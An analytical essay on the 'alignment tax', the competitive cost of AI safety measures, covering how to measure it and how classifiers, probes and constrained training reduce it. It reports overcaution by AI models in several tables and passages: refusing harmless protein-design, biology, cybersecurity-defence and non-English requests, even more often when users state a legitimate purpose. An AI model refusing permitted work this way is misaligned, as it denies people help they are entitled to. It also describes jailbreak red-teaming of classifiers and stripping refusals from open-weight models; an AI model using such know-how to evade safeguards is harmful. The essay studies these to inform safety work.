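# Can a safer AI model stay competitive? The alignment tax, what users will accept, and how rules could be made equal

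## The strategy and the cost it has to overcome

Some of the work that companies do to keep their large AI models from causing harm improves the product, but some makes it worse. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus will sometimes turn away a biology student with an ordinary homework question. If a rival sells a model of about the same quality without the filter, the student has a reason to switch. The company can then keep the filter and lose some customers, or loosen it and accept more risk. AI researchers call this competitive disadvantage the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. A few developers, most prominently Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hope to make it small enough that they can sell safer models than their rivals and still keep their place in the market.

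In 2022, OpenAI launched DALL·E 2, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions, with restrictions that prevented some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them than DALL·E 2. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, describes this case in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), but warns that it is only a correlation because the products differed in several other ways. For example, Stable Diffusion was free to download, which would have attracted users regardless of its restrictions.

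### What the tax consists of

Developers make a language model in stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous quantity of text through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model with worked examples and with rewards for good answers. Finally, the developer adds other software, often including a classifier (a separate, usually smaller program that checks requests or answers and flags dangerous ones), and serves the model to users, which uses computing power for every answer.

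Developers can add safety measures at any of these points. A change to training is a one-time cost, while a classifier adds a little to the cost of every answer.

"Alignment" in the narrow sense means getting an AI system to do what people intend. LessWrong's entry *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of making sure a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. The entry counts developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as part of this cost. People also use the term for safety measures of every kind. Leike, for example, treats DALL·E 2's content restrictions as a tax.

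Leike splits the tax into three. A performance tax is a loss of quality. If the model without safety work scores Z on some ability and the safer version scores less than Z, the safer version pays a performance tax on that ability. Users meet it as worse, slower, dearer or refused answers; the student's homework question is an everyday case. The tax attaches to one ability at a time, so a model might pay it on translation and not on programming. That is roughly what happened with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that the company trained to follow instructions using human feedback. OpenAI saw scores fall on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and it won back most of the loss by mixing pre-training text into the later training. (Leike would rather measure a performance tax by the extra computing power needed to make up the lost quality.)

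A performance tax can also be negative. People who compared answers preferred, on average, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. GPT-3 was hard to use because it hadn't been trained to be helpful, so the training that made the model better behaved also made it a better product. Leike notes that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may carry a performance tax of their own.

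The development tax is what the developer spends before release on researchers' salaries, computing power, and wages for the people who rate a model's answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so a company could align a model ten times larger with much the same effort, and the tax would shrink as a share of the budget. However, Leike expects companies to put bigger safety teams on bigger models.

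The time-to-deployment tax is the delay that safety work adds before a model's release. A model that could have gone on sale in March might go on sale in June because the safety team is still collecting ratings and fixing problems found in testing. For GPT-3, the whole process took OpenAI about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, the company could produce "a pretty good model" in three months because it could reuse data and code.

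We can't assume that trend will continue indefinitely. Leike expects existing techniques to stop working once models do tasks that humans struggle to judge. Developers would then have to build new methods, which would cause new delays. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) makes the general point that the tax can vary with how capable the technology is. "Solving" the alignment problem and devoting a constant share of resources to it forever are two special cases of this. So a low tax on this year's model is weak evidence about the tax on a much more capable one.

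At one extreme there is no tax: the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one and costs no more, so nobody has a reason to release the unaligned one. *What is an alignment tax* describes the other extreme, where an aligned system would "take forever to develop, require infinite compute, or be completely useless", and society would have to choose between unsafe AI and no AI. The tax probably lies somewhere between these extremes, according to LessWrong's entry, and only there does commercial strategy matter.

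According to the same entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sorted the possible responses into two kinds. The first is to persuade companies or governments to pay the tax and hold a system back until it is aligned. Developers could be persuaded individually, or a group of them could agree to pay together. The second is to reduce the tax, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or by making existing kinds easier to align, until developers need little persuasion to pay what remains. The two responses complement each other because companies are easier to persuade when the tax is small.

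### When the tax loses customers

How much an alignment tax hurts a developer depends on what the developer is competing for. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon as its rivals or not much later. Most real contests involve all three, to different degrees.

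These categories only roughly match Leike's. Delay reduces date-competitiveness and development spending reduces cost-competitiveness, but a classifier that doubles the price of an answer also reduces cost-competitiveness, even though users experience it as part of the performance tax.

Kokotajlo uses two extreme scenarios to show why the proportions matter. In one, the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project that takes 100 days longer loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In the other, AI takes over the economy gradually over several decades, so a 100-day delay hardly matters, while small differences in cost and quality can determine which designs spread. A safety method that is slow to develop but cheap to run therefore suits the gradual scenario but could make a project lose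 in the fast one.

Kokotajlo also raises a worry about the whole strategy. If aligned systems have to compete with unaligned ones, some unaligned system will cut ethical corners that the aligned ones will not, and this will give it an edge. Kokotajlo replies that the edge may be small, in which case it decides the outcome only where competition on cost and performance is extremely intense. Finding out how big the edge is in practice requires measurement.

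For a company in a market, the comparison that counts is with other companies. The alignment tax compares a model with the same model minus the safety work, but customers never see that second model. They see what rivals sell. The useful quantity is therefore the relative tax, a developer's own alignment tax minus its rivals'. If every developer pays 10 percent, the sum is:

10% (own tax) − 10% (rivals' tax) = 0% (relative tax)

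Customers gain nothing by switching when every product has the same alignment tax. But if one company's tax is 10 percent and its rivals' is 2 percent, its relative tax is 8 points, and customers who care about the difference can switch to a rival. Leike similarly argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot sustain a significant tax unless someone enforces alignment standards on all of them.

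Safety can still reduce developers' revenue when the relative tax is zero. Some customers will buy less AI if all of it is slower or more expensive, and Leike notes that even a company with no competitors loses revenue for each day it delays a model that people would have paid for. A relative tax of zero also requires the same tax to apply to foreign developers and to those who publish open-weight models, which users can download and strip of their safeguards.

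Customers judge the finished product, so a developer with a better underlying model can bear a higher alignment tax than its rivals and still sell the better product. Suppose buyers would rate one company's model at 100 before any safety work and its rival's at 93. A safeguard that takes 5 points off the first model leaves it at 95, still above its rival.

Developers can tolerate a much higher alignment tax on systems they don't sell. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research inside a company. If the research for each new model would cost 1 percent of that model's development budget when done by unaligned AI, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise the cost to 11 percent, which a developer might well accept. For systems sold in a market, Leike thinks that even a 10 percent performance tax "might be prohibitive". That figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the gap between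 the two cases is large enough that we can't usefully say how high the tax is without knowing what the system is for.

### The strategy as a chain of claims

Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for risks from advanced AI, described the strategy from the inside in July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and does not pretend to be neutral. Reduced to its parts, the strategy of selling a safer and nearly equal model rests on four claims:

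1. The developer can make its alignment tax small.
2. Users will bear the performance tax that remains.
3. The developer can stay close enough to the leading model to matter.
4. Rivals will come to meet a similar standard, by choice or because someone makes them.

A strong claim can make up for a weak one. If the tax fell to zero, users' patience would not matter. If a law held every developer to the same costly standard, the relative tax would vanish even though safety stayed expensive. The strategy fails when several of the claims are weak together, so that the tax is noticeable, customers are impatient, the lead is narrow and rivals are under no obligation to meet the same standard.

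**Making the tax small.** Karnofsky's model is solar power, where heavy early spending on research eventually produced something that could compete on its own merits. A developer first gets a safeguard working, then makes it cheap enough for others to adopt easily. Training from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, spread through the industry this way. Karnofsky concedes that people dispute whether it counts as a safety success, since it also made the products more useful. Researchers who design new methods now aim for a small tax from the start. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests a way of improving alignment by adding synthetic data to pre-training. It judges the tax by how complicated a technique is to implement and how much it reduces general ability, and predicts that developers will adopt techniques that score low on both.

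Even an expensive safeguard may cost little on average if few actions need it. The usual objection to costly safety measures is that a rival will undercut any company that uses them. Gooen (2026), in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, points out that this assumes the company applies them to everything. If one action in a thousand is dangerous enough to need treatment that costs 100 times as much, the total bill rises by only about 10 percent. The arithmetic is right, but it is difficult to tell which actions are dangerous, and a company that misses one has paid for the treatment without getting the protection.

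Leike is pessimistic about a 10 percent tax because business customers can easily switch models. Many of them reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send requests to it, and pointing that software at another company's model takes little work. Buyers may pay for reliable answers, but they have much less reason to pay to prevent external harms, which fall on people who neither make nor buy the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of fake intimate images, which harm the people they depict.

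**Staying close to the leader.** Karnofsky argues that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a company with one of the strongest or most popular models, including observing how such models behave in use and pressing other companies to match its practices. The company also needs resources to spare. Karnofsky attributes Anthropic's to talent. Many of its best people joined because they wanted to work on safety, so better recruitment partly offsets the alignment tax. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that fiercer competition might soon force Anthropic to put everything into keeping up, and Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility". Another objection is that a safety-minded company at the frontier speeds up everybody else. Karnofsky answers that most other players want to race anyway, and that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared these worries left the field.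 If that is right, it weakens the objection, but it also means that many rivals will not take on extra costs out of shared concern.

Karnofsky hopes that cheap safeguards and competition for staff will lead other companies to reduce risk somewhat, but says that reaching a really low level of risk would take rules that everyone has to follow. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work over time is still limited. They add that a government may likewise hesitate to slow its own developers if it thinks other governments will not slow theirs.

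The most recent attempt in the United States is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies signed an agreement with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3, the White House said the signatories, who include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had committed to minimum standards for those controls by the end of January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). All six companies are American, so even full compliance would not change the difference in alignment tax between them and developers in other countries.

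## Measuring what a safeguard costs

To measure a performance tax, a developer gives the same tasks to two versions of a model, one with the safety work and one without it, and compares the results. This takes five steps: choosing the comparison model, choosing the tasks, measuring the drop in score, counting the harmless requests that the safer version refuses, and adding any extra delay and expense. The choice of tasks alone can change the result more than threefold.

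### The comparison model and the tasks

Comparing a safeguarded model with its base model would mostly show how useful post-training is in general, because base models are hard to use, as GPT-3 was. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) argues that the ideal comparison would be with a "helpful-only" model, which gets the usual post-training without any data that teaches it to refuse. Developers don't release such models.

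Outside researchers have two substitutes. The cheaper one is to remove an open-weight model's ability to refuse. Researchers record the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which the two differ, and edit the parameters so the model can no longer produce activity along that direction. This takes no further training, so new training data can't confound the comparison.

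The more expensive substitute is to train two models that differ only in their safety data. Yoon and colleagues used this method to check their main results, which came from the cheaper one. They trained two copies of a small base model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the same 60,000 multilingual instruction examples. One copy also got another 20,000 ordinary examples, and the other got 20,000 safety examples. Any systematic difference between the copies should come from that quarter of the data. A developer can run the same comparison on its own models, and it can also test a finished product with its classifiers on and then off.

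Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Few of those questions come close to a topic that would trigger a safeguard, so the tester also needs harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, a widely used collection of these, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which is a routine way to stop a computer program.

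Some of the requests should be truly dangerous, because otherwise a model with no safeguards would get a perfect result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, also recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and usefulness together, without assuming that usefulness must fall.

### The drop in score

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as a subtraction:

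alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

If a model scores 80 on a general test before safety training and 77 afterwards, the tax is 3 points. If it scores 81 afterwards, the tax is −1 point, meaning the model improved.

The subtraction doesn't show why a score fell. Sun and colleagues concentrate on one cause, that safety training can disturb parameters the model's general abilities depend on. They also mention others, including the choice of training data, badly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of the benchmark itself. A developer needs to know which cause applies, since retraining won't fix a bad benchmark. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the tax as partly recoverable, so the loss may not be permanent.

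The formula also leaves out everything that doesn't affect the score, such as delay, price, and the difficulty of implementing a method. The most important omission is refusals, which don't affect the score if the benchmark contains nothing that a safeguard would refuse. Yoon and colleagues ran four open-weight models through ordinary benchmarks, with and without their ability to refuse. In English, the models scored between 0.6 and 2.5 points higher with it than without it. The formula would therefore give these safeguards a negative alignment tax, even if they also refused a biology student's homework question.

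### False positives

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard wrongly blocks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. It means little without the share of dangerous requests that the safeguard blocks.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The researchers wrote 47 sets of three requests for help with designing proteins. The requests in a set describe the same task but have different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. They sent each request five times to 19 models in May 2026. The table shows six of those models, all since superseded. The first column of figures covers the harmless requests, and the second covers the most dangerous group, which the study calls "dual-use".

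| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 100.0% | 66.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 points |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 points |

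The difference in the last column is a better guide than the number of refusals to how well a model tells the two groups apart. Kimi, for example, ranks near the top on refusals because it refused almost everything. False positives more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, with no increase in dual-use refusals on this test because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request.

I would not treat the last column as a pure measure of quality, though. The dual-use requests in the main test come with a legitimate research purpose, so a scientist working on a toxin antidote might consider some of the "correct" refusals false positives too.

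Opus 4.7 refused far less often in a second test. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 144 harmless biology questions to 52 models, most of which answered more than 98 percent of them. Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 percent, so it refused about 21 percent, compared with 77 percent in the protein-design test.

The two tests use different kinds of requests. The BioTIER questions are mostly short and conceptual, and those that Opus 4.7 refused cluster in subjects close to dangerous ones. Weidener and colleagues asked for step-by-step design work. Even within their test, the refusal rate of Anthropic's models on harmless requests ranged from 10 percent for predicting a protein's structure to 100 percent for making a protein more stable (a task with only three harmless requests). Neither 21 nor 77 percent is therefore a general false-positive rate for Opus 4.7. To predict lost sales,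 a developer needs the rate on the mix of requests its own customers send.

Measuring a safeguard's false-positive rate also takes many harmless requests. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) point out in *BioFirewall* that a safeguard that blocks none of 100 harmless requests could still have a true rate of nearly 3 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). By the same calculation, showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 harmless requests with no errors.

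Those 300 have to be independent of each other. Ali and colleagues built a program that screens plans for editing human genes, and it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans were independent, the true refusal rate for legitimate plans would be at most about 1 percent. But 280 of them were the same plan with a different gene's name filled in, and all 288 came from three templates. Counting only the three templates as independent cases raises the upper limit to 63 percent.

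Finally, the result needs to include the date of the test, because a company can change the filters around a model at any time without changing the model's name. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on July 2. Between the two tests, refusal rates on dangerous requests changed by 12 to 28 points for three of the models, in both directions.

### Delay and price

Safeguards that run outside the model invariably add delay and complexity, according to Sun and colleagues. Testers can measure the delay by timing the same requests with the safeguard on and off. Instead of refusing a flagged request, some products, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, fall back to a less capable model. Testers need to score these products with the fallback on and off, because counting refusals would miss the cases where the customer gets the weaker model's answer.

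That leaves the developer with a loss in points and a bill in dollars. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike proposes a way to convert the lost points into computing power. The developer gives the safer model extra computing power when it answers, until it matches the original model's score. The tax is that extra computing power as a percentage of what the original needed.

One way to use more computing power is to have the model answer several times and keep the best answer. Suppose the safer model performs as well as the original only if it always produces two answers and keeps the better one. It then uses twice as much computing power, so the alignment tax is 100 percent.

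Now suppose it needs the best of four answers, but only on 10 percent of tasks. On the other 90 percent, one answer is enough. The average work per task is:

(0.1 × 4) + (0.9 × 1) = 1.3

The original model does 1 unit of work per task, so the tax is 30 percent. Leike's post gives 40 percent for this example, and a reader pointed out the mistake. The 40 percent counts all four answers on the difficult tasks as extra work, although the original model would have produced one of them anyway.

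The conversion works only if someone or something can pick the best answer, which is easy for a sum with a known result and much harder for legal advice. The picking also costs money. The conversion fails for firm refusals, because if a filter blocks a question every time, more computing power only produces more refusals. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8 percent of the refusals by Anthropic's models gave the same kind of reason, which they read as a sign of a fixed filter with a few standard replies. False positives of this kind have to be counted separately.

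A 30 percent tax on computing power raises a developer's total cost by less than 30 percent, because computing power is only part of what the developer pays for. If it made up half the cost of serving an answer, that cost would rise by 15 percent. Producing four answers instead of one might add little delay, since a model can produce them at the same time. A classifier that has to approve each request before the model starts answering might be cheap to run but still make every customer wait.

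### Who bears the cost

A false-positive rate of 1 percent could mean that every customer is wrongly refused once in a hundred requests, or that 1 percent of customers, all in the same line of work, can't use the product at all. In the second case, the developer is likely to lose those customers.

Safeguards can hinder some users more than others, as in computer security, where defenders have to ask about the same techniques that attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests, all with a legitimate purpose, from an American competition in which student teams defend live networks against professional attackers. The models date from 2024, so the figures are no guide to what today's models refuse, but the pattern is worth knowing.

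Overall, the models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, counting vague answers that gave the students nothing to act on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6 percent. Refusal rates varied more between tasks. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malicious software, but none of the requests about reading logs.

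The models refused students more often when they explained that they had permission. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, against 11.6 percent of the rest. Students may have given explanations when they were asking for something sensitive, but the explanations themselves seem to have caused much of the difference. When Campbell and colleagues removed them from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. The models may have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them.

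A more recent test found large differences between models from the same company. Ali and colleagues asked three Claude models to screen 844 protein sequences for hazards, of which 362 were harmless and 482 were safe stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 136 of the harmless sequences (37.6 percent), nearly six times as many as Claude Opus 4.8, which declined 24 (6.6 percent). The two models were much closer on the toxin stand-ins, where Sonnet declined 83 percent and Opus 76 percent.

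The third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, assessed every sequence but cleared all 482 toxin stand-ins, so a customer who looked only at refusals might mistake it for the best of the three. Sonnet flagged only 2.4 percent of the toxin stand-ins it assessed, so its refusals don't show that it was good at spotting toxins. A laboratory that wanted a screening tool would have had good reason to reject both models.

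Language divides users as well. In August 2026, Yoon and colleagues published a comparison of four open-weight models in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They used 1,800 harmless requests that look sensitive, 300 in each language. For each request, another AI model compared the finished model's answer with the answer from the version that couldn't refuse, and chose the more helpful one. The "safety cost" in a language is how often the version without refusals won. Averaged over the five other languages, the cost differed from the cost in English as follows:

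| Model | Extra cost outside English |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (Google) | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | +10.9 points |
| Llama-3.3 (Meta) | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | −10.3 points |

Refusals explain only part of the gap. On two of the three sets of requests, the extra refusals outside English were close to zero in most cases, but a difference in helpfulness remained. When both versions answered, the winning answer usually offered more practical detail or covered more of the request. A developer that counted only refusals would miss this loss. Some of the gap may reflect a preference for longer answers. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the gap shrank to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. The AI judge seems reasonably reliable. In the three languages checked, it agreed with a native speaker 88 to 93 percent of the time when both picked a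 winner.

Qwen3's figure is negative, which seems to favor people who don't write in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that fail to engage in other languages. That is plausible for the two small Qwen models they trained themselves, which showed the same pattern, because all the safety examples were in English. I find it less convincing for the released Qwen3. On a separate test with harmful requests, that model gave unsafe answers at similar rates in English (about 7 percent) and the other languages (3 to 10 percent).

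### How measurements go wrong

In the language study, the comparison model was a version of Gemma-3 without refusals, which differed from the finished Gemma-3 in more than safety. It won only about 18 percent of the comparisons in English and 37 percent in the other languages, whereas two equally helpful models would each win 50 percent. Taken literally, these results mean that the finished Gemma-3 was more helpful in every language and that its safeguards caused no net loss of helpfulness in any of them.

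Safety training may have improved the answers, but removing the refusals may also have damaged the model. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that models treated in this way can lose some general ability. We can't separate the two explanations, so we can't infer much about the size of the tax from the 18 percent. The gap between languages is more reliable. The damage would distort it only if it were worse in some languages than in others, and Yoon and colleagues found that such differences averaged less than 2 points on ordinary benchmarks.

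A test that leaves out borderline requests can miss a real penalty. As a control, Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary instructions that no safeguard should react to. Gemma-3's extra penalty outside English fell from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to −0.1. For Korean speakers using Qwen2.5, an extra penalty of 12.2 points became an advantage of 1.4, so a developer that tested only ordinary instructions would have found no extra penalty for them.

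The opposite error is to count correct refusals as lost performance. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5 percent of the 398 dangerous requests in BioTIER in May 2026 and 73.5 percent in July. Its answers to the 144 harmless questions hardly changed. If Marshall and colleagues had scored the model only on the share of all 542 requests it answered, its score would have fallen by roughly 20 points, almost entirely because it refused more requests that it shouldn't answer for the general public.

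Some of that fall could still be a loss for particular customers. Of the 398 requests, 149 concern research that has both beneficial and harmful uses, and Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists have the answers. Refusing one of those requests is a false positive if the user is a virologist with the right credentials, but correct if the user is anonymous, so the tester has to decide who is asking before counting false positives.

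## Lowering the cost

OpenAI ran into an alignment tax while making InstructGPT, and found a way to reduce it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three training steps. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. Second, the contractors ranked different answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained another model to predict the rankings. Third, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to push GPT-3 towards answers that the ranking model scored highly.

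The last step lowered GPT-3's scores on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), and French-to-English translation. Mixing pre-training text back in recovered much of the loss and put the model ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raters liked the model's answers about as much as before.

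OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ranking model scored the resulting answers noticeably lower, and performance on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered.

Despite the lower benchmark scores, people preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The benchmarks didn't reflect this preference because they covered little of what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of the requests OpenAI received through its API, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

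The tax was negative here because the same training also fixed things that customers disliked. On tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent).

However, this doesn't apply to every kind of safety. InstructGPT wrote about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less toxic without that request and much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be. It had become better at doing what users asked. A safeguard that stops users from getting what they ask for can't offset its alignment tax this way, so a developer can hope at best for a tax close to zero.

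### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has brought the alignment tax of one such safeguard close to zero. Its classifiers block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. The company worried most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. Someone without expertise would need help with many steps to make a chemical weapon, and a universal jailbreak could get the model to help with all of them.

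Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier to check requests and another to check the model's answers. The second classifier updates its assessment after every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes. It can therefore stop a dangerous answer partway through, and customers with harmless questions don't have to wait for a check of the finished text.

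To train the classifiers, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list that permits some topics, such as school chemistry, and forbids others, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated both permitted and forbidden requests and answers for the classifiers to learn from.

The first prototype was far too strict to sell, since it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai. But about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, by Anthropic's estimate, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid them $95,000 in total, a small development tax for a company of its size.

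Anthropic then lengthened the list of permitted topics, made the training examples more varied, reset the thresholds for blocking, and built the classifiers from a smaller model. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the new version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. It raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

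The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. It also covers only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the improved method to a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74 percent. The increase in refusals was also larger for people who asked about chemistry.

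A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the required computation in several steps. The table compares the designs. The last column counts serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attack queries |
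|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.89 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| Internal probe, then a larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.51 |

Reading the request and the answer together made the classifier more accurate but cost 50 percent more than the older design. Anthropic therefore added a small classifier, about a third as expensive, to screen everything first. It passed roughly 10 percent of the traffic on to the larger one. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is:

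1/3 + (0.1 × 1) = 0.43

The rest of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software. The small classifier can have a low threshold for flagging exchanges, because a flagged exchange only gets another check. But it has to process every exchange, and it accounted for about 77 percent of the remaining cost.

The final design replaces it with a linear probe, which needs far less computation. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how dangerous the exchange looks. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

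In the finished system, the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, and blocks the answer if the result is too high. This costs 3.5 percent as much as the older design. If the older design added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, the new one adds:

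0.035 × 23.7% = 0.8%

So the extra computing is roughly 1 percent. This is approximate because the older design in the 2026 comparison differs in some details from the one whose extra computing Sharma and colleagues reported.

In a month-long test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025, the system would have refused 0.05 percent of traffic, or one query in 2,000. That share includes any queries it was right to refuse, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues' own table gives a rate of 0.073 percent for the older design, and by that comparison refusals fell by about a third. They instead contrast the new rate with the earlier 0.38 percent. Two of the system's predecessors refused even less, and its big improvement is that it needs less computing.

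It's less clear whether the new system is also harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate they would have expected three or four, but about 12 percent of the time they would have found one or none by chance. We can reasonably conclude that Anthropic made the safeguard much cheaper without making it weaker.

A biologist could also be refused far more often than the average of one in 2,000 queries, because the probe, when tested on its own, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. That average is for Sonnet 4.5 and can't be used to estimate the refusal rate under the heavier safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

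### Training that spares other skills

Safety training changes the model's parameters, so it can damage abilities unrelated to safety. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a standard method to train Meta's Llama 3 8B to prefer safe answers, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4 to 62.6 percent. Researchers have since tried three main ways to prevent this.

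**Training on the model's own outputs.** Safety training often uses example answers written by people or another model, so the model being trained learns to copy their way of reasoning along with the refusals. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead let the model answer in its own words and corrected those answers token by token.

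The corrections come from a frozen copy of the same model, which also gets a hidden instruction to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. At each token, the training pushes the model towards what the copy would have written. Where the two agree, the training changes almost nothing. On harmful requests they disagree most in the first ten tokens or so, where the answer opens with "Sure" or a refusal, so the later reasoning stays mostly unchanged.

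Fu and colleagues tested this on five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with ThinkSafe, a method that also uses the model's own answers but collects them beforehand as fixed examples. Across the five models, ThinkSafe lowered scores on mathematics, science and programming by an average of 3.5 points, and the new method lowered them by 0.4. The new method also left the models safer.

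The formula for this seemingly tiny tax leaves out refusals, which rose sharply. On one set of harmless requests, the models refused an average of 0.3 percent before the training and 11.3 percent afterwards. ThinkSafe did worse, at 17.7 percent. Refusal rates this high would still annoy many customers with either method.

**Restricting the updates.** Niu and colleagues allow only parameter changes that leave other skills intact. Suppose a tiny part of a model multiplies two inputs by the weights 3 and 5 and adds the results. Mathematics questions use only the first input, so they produce (3 × 1) + (5 × 0) = 3. Dangerous requests use both and produce 3 + 5 = 8. Safety training would lower the weights by 1 and 2. The method discards the first change and keeps the second, so the weights become 3 and 3. Mathematics questions still produce 3, but dangerous requests produce 6.

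In a real model, the weights form a large matrix W, and the inputs from general tasks form another matrix K. The method looks for changes Δ that satisfy ΔK = 0, because then:

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

The model's response to the general inputs stays the same. To build K, Niu and colleagues used 1,000 examples from mathematics, programming and common-sense tasks. Few directions in a real model are completely unused, so they treated directions that the examples barely used as unused.

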